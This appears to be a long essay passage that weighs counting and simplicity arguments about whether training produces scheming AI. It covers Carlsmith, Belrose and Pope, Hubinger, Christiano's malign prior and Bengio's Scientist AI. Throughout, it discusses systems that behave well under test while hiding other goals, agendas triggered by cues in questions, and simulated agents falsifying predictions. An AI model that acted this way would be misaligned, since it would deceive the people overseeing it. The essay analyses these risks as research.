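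Carlsmith relies on an argument he calls hazy, unprincipled and informal. There seem to be many ways for a system to end up scheming and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone has a strong account of why training would avoid schemers. The number of goals matters here, but it doesn't determine a probability. Carlsmith contrasts a schemer with a system that seeks reward because it wants its developers to get pay rises. Nobody can rule that out either, but it requires one particular motive, so he wouldn't give it significant weight by default. He also suspects that the hazy argument sways him partly because he has spent time among people who take scheming seriously.

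Carlsmith cites a related argument from Mark Xu that counts reasons instead of goals. A powerful system is likely to pursue many things because they are useful for something else, and few for their own sake. Xu infers that, for any given objective, most of the systems that pursue it do so as a means. Most systems that try to do well in training would therefore have some further purpose. Here too, "most" has no definite meaning without a measure over systems.

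Scheming seems common to Carlsmith when he thinks about the space of possible goals, but it seems a rather specific explanation when he imagines why one real system performs well. Weighing both, he puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a system that has goals and understands its own situation.

### A parody about addition

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, put the figure at perhaps 0.1% or less. They reply to Carlsmith with an argument of the same form that has a false conclusion. A network overfits when it gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. To generalise, a network has to compute a fairly specific function, while an overfitting network can do almost anything on examples it hasn't seen. More networks therefore overfit than generalise, and the false conclusion is that we should expect training to produce one that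 overfits.

Their example is a network that Caballero and colleagues trained to add two four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100,000,000 possible problems, and each has one of 19,999 possible answers, from 0 to 19,998. The number of functions from problems to answers is therefore

19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 1.10 × 10^430,100,828

The training set had 992 problems. A function that gets those right can give any answer to each of the others, so about 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 functions have a perfect training score.

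Specifying one answer out of 19,999 takes log₂ 19,999 ≈ 14.29 bits, so a table of answers to all hundred million problems takes about 1.43 billion bits, or 179 megabytes. The 992 training answers fix only about 14,200 of those bits, or one in 100,000. If every function that fits the training set were equally likely, the network would get only about 5,000 of the remaining problems right, by luck. Belrose and Pope tried to calculate the chance that such a function gets more than half of the new problems right, but the number was too small for their software. Calculated with logarithms, the probability is about 2^(−614 million), which corresponds to 614 million bits.

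Yet networks trained on this problem do generalise. Belrose and Pope add that wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones and never worse, although we would expect the opposite from counting functions, since wider networks can represent more of them.

Belrose and Pope show, using an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, that networks can represent the bad functions, so these can't be left out of the count as impossible. Goldstein's team changed the training objective so that it also rewarded a network for failing on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks scored nearly perfectly on the training set but below 53% on new examples, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training on the same task reached 98.5%. The bad networks had parameter settings close to those of the good one, so ordinary training didn't reach bad solutions even though they were nearby.

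Belrose and Pope conclude that gradient descent is nothing like drawing at random from the functions that fit the training set. They blame the principle of indifference for the mistake. Philosophers have long known that this principle gives contradictory answers when people divide up the possibilities differently. Belrose and Pope make the same complaint about Carlsmith's "hazy" counting argument. "Lots of ways" to overfit would once have seemed just as good a reason to expect overfitting, which many machine learning researchers did expect.

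The parody refutes giving every function the same probability, but it is less clear that it applies to scheming. Researchers know that networks generalise because they test them on new problems. A scheming system would also answer those problems correctly, so in this sense it would generalise well. The success of deep learning shows that training makes some functions much more likely than others, but it doesn't show which of two goals a system has when both would lead to the same correct answers.

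### Counting every way to write the program

In the discussion under the essay, Hubinger objected that a counting argument should count programs, including every variant of each program, rather than functions. He asked readers to find the faulty step in an argument about fitting a universal prior to a finite set of points on a straight line. The argument is that there is only one way to implement a line, whereas a program that memorises the points can do anything elsewhere, so there are more ways to memorise, memorising has more total weight, and the learner will memorise.

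Belrose and Pope's reasoning implies that the mistake is the step from "more ways" to "more weight". Hubinger thinks that step is valid. He thinks the mistake is the claim that there is only one way to implement a line. Many programs compute the same line, because adding comments or other padding to the shortest one doesn't change what it computes.

Suppose there are 20 points and each height takes 10 binary digits to record. Memorising the heights takes 200 digits. Recording a line takes 20 digits, 10 for the slope and 10 for the starting height. Suppose also that the instructions take another 30 digits in either case and that the tape has 300 squares.

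| | Squares the program fixes | Free squares | Ways to fill them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 50 | 250 | 2²⁵⁰ |
| Memorised points | 230 | 70 | 2⁷⁰ |

The 70 free squares after the memorised points can hold the heights of seven more points, in any combination. That gives 2⁷⁰ different functions against one line, which is the count used in the parody. The free squares after the line program are padding and don't change what it computes, but the line still has 2¹⁸⁰ times as many tapes, so counting tapes overwhelmingly favours it.

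The same correction reverses the result in the addition example. Suppose a program for addition takes 200 bits more than a program that reads answers from a table. All the tables that agree with the training set have a combined weight of about 2^(−14,200), because they must match the 992 training answers but can give any answer elsewhere. Addition is then favoured by about 14,000 bits. With only ten training problems, the answers would fix just 143 bits, and the tables would be favoured by 57 bits. By this count, a learner should switch from memorising to generalising as the number of examples grows.

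Belrose and Pope also parody the argument from simplicity. They say that an overfitting network could output a constant on every problem outside the training set, and that since a constant is simpler than addition, a preference for simplicity should also lead to overfitting. But such a program must also store 992 answers and recognise the problems they belong to, which makes it at least 14,200 bits long, far longer than a program that adds.

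One of the essay's authors answered Hubinger that the universal prior isn't indifferent. No distribution can give every infinite string of digits the same positive probability, and the universal prior gives exponentially more weight to short programs, which is a substantive assumption. Hubinger replied that the preference for short programs follows from the coin flips, which treat 0 and 1 alike. But someone still has to choose to give equal treatment to squares of tape rather than to functions or goals.

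The author's more serious objection was that deep learning doesn't search through programs of different lengths. It adjusts numbers in a circuit whose structure, size and running time stay fixed. Hubinger agreed that the universal prior is a poor description of training in many ways. He said he was using it to catch mistakes in reasoning, much as a proof checker catches invalid steps without establishing that the premises are true. That is enough to defend counting arguments against the parody, but it doesn't show that trained networks match the count, which experiments would have to test.

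### How many honest programs there are

Hubinger's talk had seemed to make the mistake he was now correcting. In it he compared his three kinds of system to figures from Christian history. Jesus Christ stands for internal alignment, because he wants what God wants by nature. Martin Luther stands for corrigible alignment, because he consults the Bible to find out what God wants. Blaise Pascal stands for scheming, because he argued that it is prudent to behave as God wishes, whatever one cares about. Hubinger said that there is essentially only one Christ, but several Luthers and a huge number of Pascals.

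A critic asked how there could be only one honest system if the count was over programs or parameter settings, since each of these has countless variants. Hubinger answered that he had been explaining the idea at a high level in a talk. He accepted that the universal prior would include infinitely many variants, and said that he usually prefers priors that cap the total computation, which makes the number finite.

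Real networks have many variants. If a layer has 1,000 hidden units, one can reorder them, along with their connections, without changing any output. That gives 1,000! orderings, about 4 × 10^2,567, which is worth about 8,500 bits. But a scheming network of the same shape has just as many orderings, so these bits usually cancel. A difference in the number of variants would matter, for example if an honest network left more parameters free to take any value.

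So the critic's point shows that the argument can't assume "only one", but not that honest programs outnumber scheming ones. The critic also noted that nobody understands parameter settings well enough to count them by goal. Another participant put the burden of proof on the other side, arguing that the claim that more parameter settings correspond to scheming than to honesty is empirical and could easily be false. Hubinger's talk gives reasons to expect scheming goals to be shorter, but doesn't count parameter settings by goal.

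### One goal against a class of goals

A class of goals can be probable even if every goal in it is improbable. The weight of a class is the sum of the weights of its members:

weight of class C = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(g)) over all goals g in C

where ℓ(g) is the length of goal g. Suppose that the honest goal takes 15 bits and that there are 2⁵⁰ scheming goals of 60 bits each. The honest goal has weight 2⁻¹⁵. Each scheming goal has weight 2⁻⁶⁰, so it is 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, times less probable. Together, though, the scheming goals have weight 2⁵⁰ × 2⁻⁶⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰, and as a class they beat the honest goal by 32 to 1. The same figures can support almost any conclusion, depending on how one counts:

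| How the probability is assigned | Odds |
|---|---|
| Equally to every goal | 2⁵⁰ to 1 for scheming |
| By length, adding up each class | 32 to 1 for scheming |
| Equally to honesty and scheming | Even |
| By length, using only the shortest goal in each class | 2⁴⁵ to 1 for honesty |

This is close to the case Hubinger set up in his reply. He said he would usually argue that the simplest scheming objective is shorter than the simplest aligned one, but that this is an argument from simplicity. To isolate the counting argument, he assumed instead that the simplest aligned objective is shorter. Scheming objectives can then be more probable in total only if there are enough of them.

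Another participant pointed out that this assumes a single objective that performs well without scheming. There might be many, since a system's model of the world could contain many things that correlate almost perfectly with reward. They might not match the developers' intentions exactly, but a system that pursued them without scheming could still be safe in practice. Hubinger agreed, and said he had chosen the simplest possible version to show that the form of the argument was sound. Allowing for many acceptable goals can reverse the result. If there are 2²⁰ of them at 28 bits each, their combined weight is 2⁻⁸, four times that of the scheming class. At a given length, the class with more goals gets more weight, and nobody has a list of the goals in either class.

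### When the shortest member is enough

Hubinger's talk replaced each sum with its largest term, comparing only the shortest program in each class. Levin's theorem about the universal prior, known as the coding theorem, seems to justify this. For some constant c, every output x satisfies

K(x) − c ≤ −log₂ m(x) ≤ K(x)

The right-hand inequality holds because the shortest program, of length K(x), is one of those whose weights add up to m(x). The left-hand inequality is more surprising, because it means that however many other programs produce x, they can't make m(x) more than 2ᶜ times the weight of the shortest program. Padding therefore makes little difference under the universal prior.

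But the theorem covers the many programs that produce one output, and a class of goals has many outputs. In the example above, the shortest scheming goal has weight 2⁻⁶⁰ and the whole class has weight 2⁻¹⁰. Using the shortest goal's weight for the class underestimates it by 50 bits and favours the wrong side.

The error is smaller if a short program can list the class. "Run the listing program and stop at the first goal" describes a goal, and is only slightly longer than the listing program. So if 20 bits are enough to list the scheming goals, at least one of them takes not much more than 20 bits. Suppose every scheming goal has the form "make as many objects as possible with serial number s", where the wording takes 10 bits and s has 50 binary digits. A typical goal of this kind takes 60 bits. But fifty zeros are easy to describe, so the goal with that serial number might take only 15 or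 20 bits. The shortcut is then off by 5 or 10 bits instead of 50.

A class in which no goal takes fewer than 60 bits must therefore lack a short rule that generates it. Scheming goals may well have a short rule, since "anything that reaches beyond the episode" sounds brief, and Hubinger's shortcut of comparing the shortest member of each class would then estimate their weight fairly well. The shortcut may be less accurate for honest goals, because a program that lists every goal close enough to what the developers want must contain a standard for "close enough", which could take many bits. The shortest honest goal could then weigh much less than the whole honest class, which would bias the comparison towards scheming.

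### Whether counting and simplicity are the same argument

In a later exchange under Belrose and Pope's essay, one critic said the parody had made an important and underappreciated point, and asked what a correct counting argument would look like. The critic wrote that if simpler goals are more probable, one shouldn't imagine choosing at random from a huge set of equally probable goals.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that counting and simplicity are "two sides of the same coin". Counting gives a long list of other goals, such as "the goal is aardvark" and "the goal is abacus", but only one entry for "the goal is helpfulness". Simplicity depends on length, and "the goal is" is a shorter string than "the goal is helpfulness". A program that stops after "the goal is" would take its goal from whatever came next in the computer's memory. Leaving the goal unspecified saves bits,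 which can then be filled in many ways.

Byrnes is right for the coin-flip tape. If "the goal is" takes 10 bits and a particular word takes another 50, there are 2⁵⁰ ways to complete the unfinished program. Saying that these 2⁵⁰ goals of 60 bits each have a combined weight of 2⁻¹⁰ is equivalent to saying that one 10-bit program has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰. This equivalence also explains why neither argument, correctly stated, implies that networks will overfit.

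The critic wasn't persuaded that "counting" was still the right word. Most lottery tickets lose, so any given ticket will probably lose. That inference works because all tickets have the same chance. But if a biased coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, one can be very confident that its bias is close to 0.6, even though almost every possible guess about the bias is wrong. The critic asked what counting added if goals were already weighted by their simplicity.

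Another participant answered that one multiplies the number of possibilities by their relative probability, and that most goals come out misaligned under every measure that seems reasonable. The second claim needs an argument for each measure, which the exchange doesn't include. To answer the critic's question, counting works when many goals have similar weights and none dominates, as with the 2⁵⁰ goals of 60 bits. When one short goal has most of the weight, as the dock did for the robot, the number of longer goals hardly matters.

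The critic pointed out that in CoinRun, placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of training episodes was enough to make the program go for the coin, even though astronomically many strange policies would also have matched those episodes. The critic argued that if having many ways to perform well in training were a good reason to expect the wrong one, the same reasoning would rule out speech synthesis and assistants that follow instructions they haven't seen before.

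Byrnes thinks scheming is different, because a schemer can pursue any goal and still give the right answers, so varying the training examples removes none of its possible goals from the count. But the CoinRun programs can't scheme, and Byrnes wasn't sure that scheming is a good way to think about the best current language models either. He was counting goals only for a system assumed to be capable of effective deception already, and he said that if scheming is ruled out for other reasons, counting arguments provide negligible evidence of disaster. His reply persuaded the critic to lower a rating of the essay from +9 to +1, though the critic still disputed the general claim that training won't give people what they want.

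### Random draws and cumulative searches

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges objects more broadly to treating the outcome as a random draw. Creationists calculate that a working protein is as unlikely as one in 10⁷⁷ (256 bits), or one in 10¹⁵⁰ (498 bits), and conclude that evolution couldn't have produced it. They assume that all the bits have to arrive at once, whereas natural selection accumulates them over generations. They also ignore how similar working proteins are. The proteins behind red and green colour vision are about 96% alike, so evolution didn't have to build the second from nothing.

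Gyges finds the same mistake in a paper by van Rooij and colleagues on whether machines can learn to behave like people. They estimate that a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10²⁷⁰ possible situations (897 bits) and argue that learning to handle them from data is intractable. But nearly all of those situations are nonsense that no conversation would contain. Gyges also discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of the view that advanced AI would kill everyone. Yudkowsky has written about the space of minds that a trillion bits can specify, and Gyges reads his pessimism as assuming a random draw from a space like that. But developers start from existing systems and data that people produced, and search nearby.

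The size of a space does show that strange minds are possible, a weaker claim that Gyges mostly accepts. His criticism concerns the probability of reaching them. Like the parody about addition, it defeats any argument that gives equal weight to every point in an enormous space. Both do much less against an argument that uses a weighted measure, because a preference for short or nearby programs already departs from the random draw.

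A cumulative search also cannot separate an honest system from a scheming one by score if both give the same answers. But when candidates do score differently, a count of possibilities can be a poor guide to what selection will produce. Another critic of counting arguments gives the example of animals with legs. Among all the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, those that also produce legs might be a vanishingly small fraction. Yet most of the intelligent animals that evolved have legs, because legs were useful along the way. Predicting this from a count would also have required knowing which creatures came first and which traits their surroundings favored.

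## Why the same method has supported opposite conclusions

Hubinger counts fewer bits for a scheming goal than for an honest one. Other researchers have used the same rule, which halves the probability for each extra bit, and concluded that a hidden goal is very improbable. They differ in what they assume a program already contains. Hubinger assumes that every candidate program already has a planner with a goal. If the simplest candidate has no planner, then adding one takes extra bits.

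### Adding an agent to a theory that works without one

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts things without pursuing goals of its own. One part generates theories about what caused the data, and a neural network uses them to estimate how probable an answer is. The system keeps many theories at once and weights them by Bayes' rule.

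A theory might fit the data and also contain an agent with its own aims, which could tilt the system's answers to serve those aims. Bengio and colleagues give two reasons to expect such theories to have little weight. First, describing the agent takes extra bits. Ten extra bits divide the prior by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and an elaborate agenda would probably need many more. Second, tampering with a working theory risks making its predictions worse. Limited computing power adds to this risk, because any computation the network uses to plan a takeover leaves less for accurate answers. They also say that this threat needs more research.

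The prediction penalty can be large. If a theory with an agenda gives each of 1,000 observations 1% less probability than the plain theory does, its likelihood is lower by a factor of about 23,000 (1/0.99¹⁰⁰⁰), a penalty of 14.5 bits. But a hidden goal that shows up only outside the tests changes none of those predictions, so the penalty is zero and the test results cancel out of the comparison, as they did for the delivery robot.

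Limited computing power would still count against an agenda that plans all the time, since planning would make some predictions worse. An agenda that only checks each question for a cue would need very little computing power. Scientist AI is supposed to keep no memory between questions, so the cue would have to be in the question itself, but a date or a topic might be enough.

The length penalty applies even when two theories predict identical behaviour. However, the plain theory is 1,024 times more probable than a theory that adds one particular agenda, and there are 1,024 strings of ten binary digits. Suppose one digit after the theory marks it as complete (0) or extended (1). A theory of n digits then takes n + 1 digits if it is complete and n + 11 with a ten-digit addition. Each extended theory is 1,024 times less probable than the plain one, but all 1,024 together are exactly as probable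 as the plain theory.

The total also depends on how the code marks an extension. Suppose one of the 32 possible five-bit endings marks an extension and the other 31 mark the theory as complete. The plain theory then outweighs all its extensions together by at least 31 to 1, however many there are.

These totals count every string of digits as an agenda, but most strings would do nothing useful. An agenda needs a working planner and a link from it to the system's answers. Suppose this machinery takes 200 bits to specify and the goal takes another 50. Each agenda then has 2⁻²⁵⁰ of the plain theory's weight. There are 2⁵⁰ possible goals, so all the agendas together have 2⁻²⁰⁰. Adding up the goals cancels the 50 bits for the goal but not the 200 for the machinery, so the odds against a hidden agenda are still about 10⁶⁰ to 1.

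The length penalty therefore holds despite the objection about numbers, provided that the plain theory lacks the machinery for planning, but it may already have it. A theory that predicts what people do has to describe how they plan, and Bengio and colleagues want their system to understand deceptive agents without being one. If the theory already describes planning, an agenda needs only enough bits to reuse that description and connect it to the answers. If this takes 20 bits instead of 200, the odds against an agenda are about a million to one, but nobody knows which figure is closer.

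### Agents that nobody has to write

In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described how a short program could contain agents even though nobody wrote a planner into it. Bengio and colleagues cite him as the source of the worry about hidden agendas. Christiano's argument is about the universal prior, which puts no limit on how long a program may run.

He imagines that someone records a camera's output as a sequence of bits and uses the universal prior to predict the next ones, and that important decisions depend on the predictions. We would hope that the shortest program that fits the recording simulates our universe and reads off what the camera sees. Such a program can state the laws of physics briefly, but it also has to locate the camera. If the universe has 10²² planets the size of Earth, choosing the planet takes 73 bits and choosing a square metre on its surface takes another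 49, for a total of 122 before any instructions for decoding the camera's signal.

A rival program simulates a different universe, also with simple laws. Christiano expects that a Turing machine with only two to four states, the internal settings that help determine its next step, could run a universe rich enough for life. If the program runs long enough, life evolves, spreads, and comes to control much of that universe. The program contains no code for planning, because the planners evolve under the simulated physics.

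If the inhabitants discover that their physics is simple, they can infer that anyone who uses the universal prior gives some weight to a program that simulates them. They might then work out which sequences people elsewhere use for important decisions, and copy one of these wherever a short program would be likely to read it. They would copy it correctly until a prediction mattered to them, and then change it. Until then, their program and the camera program give the same output. Cole Wyeth, in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, calls the universe where the predictions are made Predictoria and the inhabitants' universe Adversaria.

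| What takes bits | Camera program | Adversaria program |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | The laws of our universe | The laws of some universe with life |
| Reading the output | Where the camera is and how to decode it | A place that the inhabitants made easy to read |
| Choosing the sequence | Nothing more | Which of the important sequences they copy |
| Conduct | Nothing | How rarely a civilisation tries this, and when it changes a digit |

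One reader objected that the Adversaria program must be longer, since it has to specify the camera's sequence as well as an agent that wants to falsify it. Christiano replied that the physics already produces the agents, and the camera program has to specify physics too. The inhabitants also need to choose only among sequences worth influencing. If those are one in a quadrillion of all possible sequences, this saves log₂ 10¹⁵, or about 50 bits. In the example above, that would reduce the 122 bits for finding the camera to 72.

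The inhabitants don't have to do this reliably either. A 1 in 1,000 chance that a civilisation tries it adds ten bits, and a 1 in 100 chance adds fewer than seven. Christiano excluded programs that do nothing interesting and put the initial weight of such programs above one in a million or one in a billion (20 or 30 bits). He thought they would probably make up the largest part of the prior whenever someone used it for an important decision.

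Solomonoff's bound on total error gives as little protection here as it did for the robot. Suppose the Adversaria programs outweigh the camera program by 1,000 to 1. When the inhabitants falsify a digit, the predictor gives the true digit a probability of about 1 in 1,000. It therefore loses about ten bits, which is well within the bound if the camera program is more than a hundred bits long.

The problem might still arise in practice, even though no physical computer can run the universal prior. A participant in the discussion under Wyeth's post said that one can instead give equal probability to all programs of some fixed length that finish within a fixed time. This version has a similar guarantee about total error. But if the time limit is too short for life to evolve in a simulation, the Adversaria program can't pass the tests.

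### Whether the inhabitants can find the output

A critic of Christiano's argument doubted that the inhabitants could control the reference machine's output. The machine calculates on work tapes and writes its answer on a separate output tape. The inhabitants exist in the patterns on the work tapes and never observe the output. They may learn every law of their universe without learning which events make the machine write a 0 or a 1.

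The critic described a small machine with ten states and 80 output instructions. Each instruction could be "write 0", "write 1" or "write nothing", which gives 3⁸⁰ possible lists. Guessing the right list would take 127 bits, far more than the 50 that the inhabitants save by copying only important sequences. They couldn't work out the list by reasoning either, because nothing they can observe depends on it.

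Christiano replied that the inhabitants don't need the whole list of output rules. Most rules produce nothing anyone could control, so the inhabitants can ignore those and try to influence many of the others at once. His example is a universe that follows the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A camera's recording in that universe would be the state of a hard drive, spread over very many moving cells, and a program would need many instructions to extract it. The inhabitants could instead write the same digits into a single cell, one after another, and repeat them in many places.

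This reply is persuasive for output rules that read something simple about the simulated universe, because the inhabitants only have to make their message easier to read than an ordinary camera, which nobody designed for that purpose. The critic later accepted that the inhabitants know slightly more than nothing about the output, since it is probably simple relative to their world, but still thought their control would be very limited.

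A program may also need bits to specify when to start reading. Picking one of 10¹⁸ possible moments could take 60 bits. Another participant noticed that the program could instead wait for a short pattern that would rarely occur naturally. The inhabitants could plan for as long as they liked before producing it. The camera program also has to specify when to start, so some of these bits are added to both programs and cancel when the two are compared.

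### From 66 bits behind to 10 bits ahead

In the other objection, the critic accepted that choosing only among important sequences saves bits but denied that this requires agents. A program could search for sequences that matter to decision-makers and then output one of them without altering it. This program and the inhabitants' program would both need bits to pick this camera's sequence from all the important ones, so those bits would cancel. Christiano had argued that describing the universal prior inside a program takes far more bits than describing a universe with life. The critic thought the inhabitants' program needed those extra bits too.

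The critic then estimated the remaining costs:

| What has to happen | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 18 bits | 10–50 |
| The machine has not yet begun its output | 18 bits | 10–30 |
| The agents guess correctly how to control the output | 40 bits | 18–150 |
| They decide to copy important sequences | 15 bits | 8–35 |
| They decide to falsify a prediction | 5 bits | 1–12 |
| **Total for the agents** | **96 bits** | |
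| **Honest search for important sequences** | **30 bits** | 18–100 |

On the best guesses, the honest search is 66 bits shorter, which gives odds of about 7 × 10¹⁹ to 1 in its favour. The ranges show how far the critic thought each guess might move after an hour's work on it. The critic expected high values to go with other high values. The honest program is 29 bits shorter with every guess at the low end of its range, and 177 bits shorter with every guess at the high end.

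Christiano disputed the list more than the individual figures. He suggested replacing the first three items with one program that searches possible worlds for patterns their inhabitants could have made to influence the prior. The critic agreed that this would save a significant number of bits. Describing the output this way, the critic lowered the third item from 40 bits to 25, and guessed that a search for deliberate messages and a search for important sequences differed by no more than 8 to 15 bits.

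Suppose the search for messages takes 15 bits instead of 30. With 20 bits for the agents' two decisions, their total is 35, and the honest program is favoured by 32 to 1. But a search that mostly finds deliberate messages has already selected civilisations that decided to send one. Christiano argued that the bits needed for that decision would then largely disappear. Without the 15 bits for that decision, the agents' total is 20, and they are favoured by 1,024 to 1. The odds have moved by 76 bits since the critic's first estimate, although nobody has written any of these programs.

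The two decisions also depend on psychology. The critic's 20 bits mean that only about one civilisation in a million would try to falsify a prediction, which Christiano found surprisingly low, though not indefensible. The five bits for falsifying a prediction mean that 31 out of 32 civilisations that try to influence the output would do so to survive, believing that their simulation ends when it makes a mistake. Christiano was most uncertain whether any advanced civilisation would want to influence the prior at all. There is little reason to manipulate the universal prior if nobody uses it to make decisions.

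The debate has continued on the online forum LessWrong under the name of the malign prior. LessWrong's list of posts on it, *Malign Prior Arguments*, includes one titled "The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal." Wyeth came to take the argument more seriously but kept many reservations about whether it works. In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised a doubt about computing power rather than bits. The inhabitants would have to understand the prior well enough to control it, and do so with less computing power than using the prior takes.

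### What each count takes as given

| Whose count | Given before counting starts | What takes bits | Favoured program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | A theory that predicts the data without an agent | Having any agent, including its planner and its goal | One with no agent |
| Hubinger | A world model and a planner with some goal | Which goal the planner has | A scheming one |
| Christiano | A reference machine with unlimited running time | Physics, the place where the output is read, and the inhabitants' choices | A simulated universe with agents |

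Hubinger's result and the length penalty can both be correct for the same set of programs. Suppose a theory of the world takes 50,000 bits, a planner takes 200, a pointer to the intended goal takes 60 and the simplest scheming goal takes 30. The honest agent is then 50,260 bits long and the scheming agent 50,230. Each extra bit halves a program's probability, so the scheming agent is about a billion times as probable as the honest one, which is the comparison Hubinger would make, and 2²³⁰ times less probable than the theory without an agent, which is the comparison Bengio and colleagues would make.

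Whether the 50,000-bit theory belongs in the comparison depends on the task. If the task is to answer questions about a fixed set of data, a program without an agent can pass. Hubinger's training tasks require a planner, so that program would fail tests on them. Bengio and colleagues don't offer the same reassurance about systems with planners. They expect agents trained to maximise reward to develop dangerous subgoals such as self-preservation, and they propose Scientist AI as an alternative.

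Even the 50,000-bit theory would be shorter under Christiano's count. With unlimited running time, a program can state the laws of physics and derive everything else, so a few hundred bits might replace a detailed description. The choice of universe and output channel then matters, and planners can appear without the 200 bits.

A limit on computing time removes much of that advantage. Bengio and colleagues give the example of quantum physics, whose equations are compact but take far too much computation to apply to large molecules. An AI with limited computing would therefore rely more on chemistry for large molecules, and on biology for still larger systems. Simulating a universe until a civilisation evolves would take much more computation than simulating a molecule. Scientist AI could therefore be safe from Christiano's agents even if he is right about the universal prior, but its protection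 would come from the computation needed to run their program, not from the program's length.

Whether the length penalty protects against scheming depends on what people ask the system to do. Bengio and colleagues warn that asking for plans of action could bring back some of the risks of agents. If good answers require a planner, every program that passes the tests contains the planner's 200 bits, so those bits don't affect the comparison. The penalty then favors a scheming goal, which takes 30 bits to specify, over the intended goal, which takes 60.

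## What the count depends on, and whether its result is a probability

The length of a goal, such as 30 bits for a scheming goal or 60 bits for the intended one, depends on the programming language. In another language, the same two goals would have different lengths, and the scheming goal might be the longer one. Carlsmith calls this an obvious issue for Hubinger's measure, since anyone who imagines rewriting a network as ordinary code has to choose a language. A change of language only adds a constant, and he says people often dismiss the issue for that reason, but the constant can be much larger than the differences in length between goals.

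### What a change of language can do

The claim about the constant comes from the invariance theorem. A universal machine can imitate any other machine if its input begins with the right instructions, called an emulator. Let K_U(s) be the Kolmogorov complexity of s on machine U, and let K_U(V) be the length of the shortest emulator that makes U behave like machine V. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, states the theorem as:

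K_U(s) ≤ K_U(V) + K_V(s)

The proof is that U outputs s when given an emulator for V followed by V's shortest program for s, so U's shortest program for s can't be longer than the two combined. The same holds with the machines swapped. If each emulator is 1,000 bits long, any goal's shortest programs on the two machines differ in length by at most 1,000 bits.

But a comparison involves two goals, and their lengths can change in opposite directions. Suppose goal A takes 5,000 bits on U and goal B takes 5,050, so A is shorter by 50 bits. On V, A might take 6,000 bits and B 4,050, so B is shorter by 1,950. This shifts the gap by 2,000 bits, the most the theorem allows, and changes the odds by a factor of about 10⁶⁰².

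A shift of that size could reverse any of the differences that researchers have estimated. Carlsmith put the advantage of a scheming goal at no more than 50 bits, and the critic of Christiano's argument began with a gap of 66 bits. A gap of 10,000 bits would be too large to reverse, but Hubinger mentioned that figure only to show how large a gap might be.

Mathematicians can usually ignore the constant because they study strings of unlimited length. An extra 1,000 bits makes little difference when a string's shortest program is a billion bits long. Müller points out that artificial intelligence and physics often deal with short strings, for which the constant does matter. It therefore matters for a pointer in a goal slot, which is a very short string.

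The 2,000 bits is a worst case. If U's shortest programs for both goals begin with the same emulator of V, its length cancels, as the length of the robot's navigation code did, and the gap stays the same. The order of two goals changes only when one language has a shortcut for one of them that the other language lacks.

### A one-digit word for the mailroom

Müller shows how much a shortcut built into a machine can change a string's probability. The example is a string that records a million coin flips. An ordinary machine almost certainly has no short program for this string, so its universal prior gives the string a probability of about 2⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. A second machine prints the string and stops if its input starts with 0. If its input starts with 1, it runs the rest of the input as the ordinary machine would. The second machine is also universal, because it can do anything the first can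 with one extra digit of input, but its prior gives the same string a probability above 1/2.

We can treat the robot's goals the same way. In the new language, the program 0 means "go to the mailroom", and 1 followed by any program in the old language means what that program meant before.

| Goal | Old language | New language |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | 12 bits | 13 bits |
| Mailroom | 15 bits | 1 bit |
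| Mailroom on weekdays, dock at weekends | 20 bits | 21 bits |
| Odds between dock and mailroom | 8 to 1 for the dock | 4,096 to 1 for the mailroom |

The engineers' records are the same in both columns. The new language is only slightly contrived, because rigging a language to favour a goal with a short program takes few bits. To emulate the new language, the old one needs little more than the 15-bit mailroom program and a rule for reading the first digit.

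The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty in the 1950s without mentioning computers. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone has already observed it, or blue and nobody has. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, but calling all emeralds green implies that the unobserved ones are green, while calling them all grue implies that those are blue. "Grue" looks more complicated only because we define it using "green" and "blue". Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue if observed, otherwise green) would have to define "green" as "grue if observed, otherwise bleen".

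Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, applies the example to the universal prior. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, the second program is shorter. After ten zeros, users of the two machines would expect different digits, and the theory does not specify which machine to use. A system that behaves well under test and a system that behaves well until it has a chance to do otherwise are related in the same way as green and grue. The second description seems longer to people because of the words they have.

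### Whether more data would settle it

Defenders of the universal prior reply that the choice of machine stops mattering as evidence accumulates. By the invariance theorem, the prior from one machine is never smaller than a fixed fraction of the prior from another. Each prior therefore gives some probability to anything that has some probability under the other, and a standard theorem shows that their predictions almost surely converge as the same data are added to both. Neth accepts this but notes that it offers no help in the short run. It also doesn't help the robot's engineers, because their tests leave the odds unchanged. Two people who use the two languages in the table will not agree about the robot until they have watched it in the building with the basement dock.

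Neth mainly argues that even long-run agreement disappears when someone tries to use the prior. No program can compute the prior, so a person or an AI system would have to use a computable approximation. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that every computable predictor fails on some sequence that follows a definite rule. A program can generate such a sequence by repeatedly running the predictor and writing down whichever next digit it rates as less likely. The predictor then never gives the correct digit a probability above 1/2. For instance, a predictor that treats every digit as a fair coin flip will still give zero a probability of 1/2 after any number of zeros in a row.

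Two approximations can have different blind spots, so nothing guarantees that they will converge. They may even approach complete disagreement given the same data. Defenders of the universal prior must therefore either keep the convergence theorem and accept a prior that nobody can use, or use an approximation and give up the guarantee that the choice of language eventually stops mattering as data accumulate. Neth doubts that a physical system can hold an uncomputable belief in any meaningful sense, which is a problem for defenders who might reply that they really believe the uncomputable prior and use the approximation only to report it.

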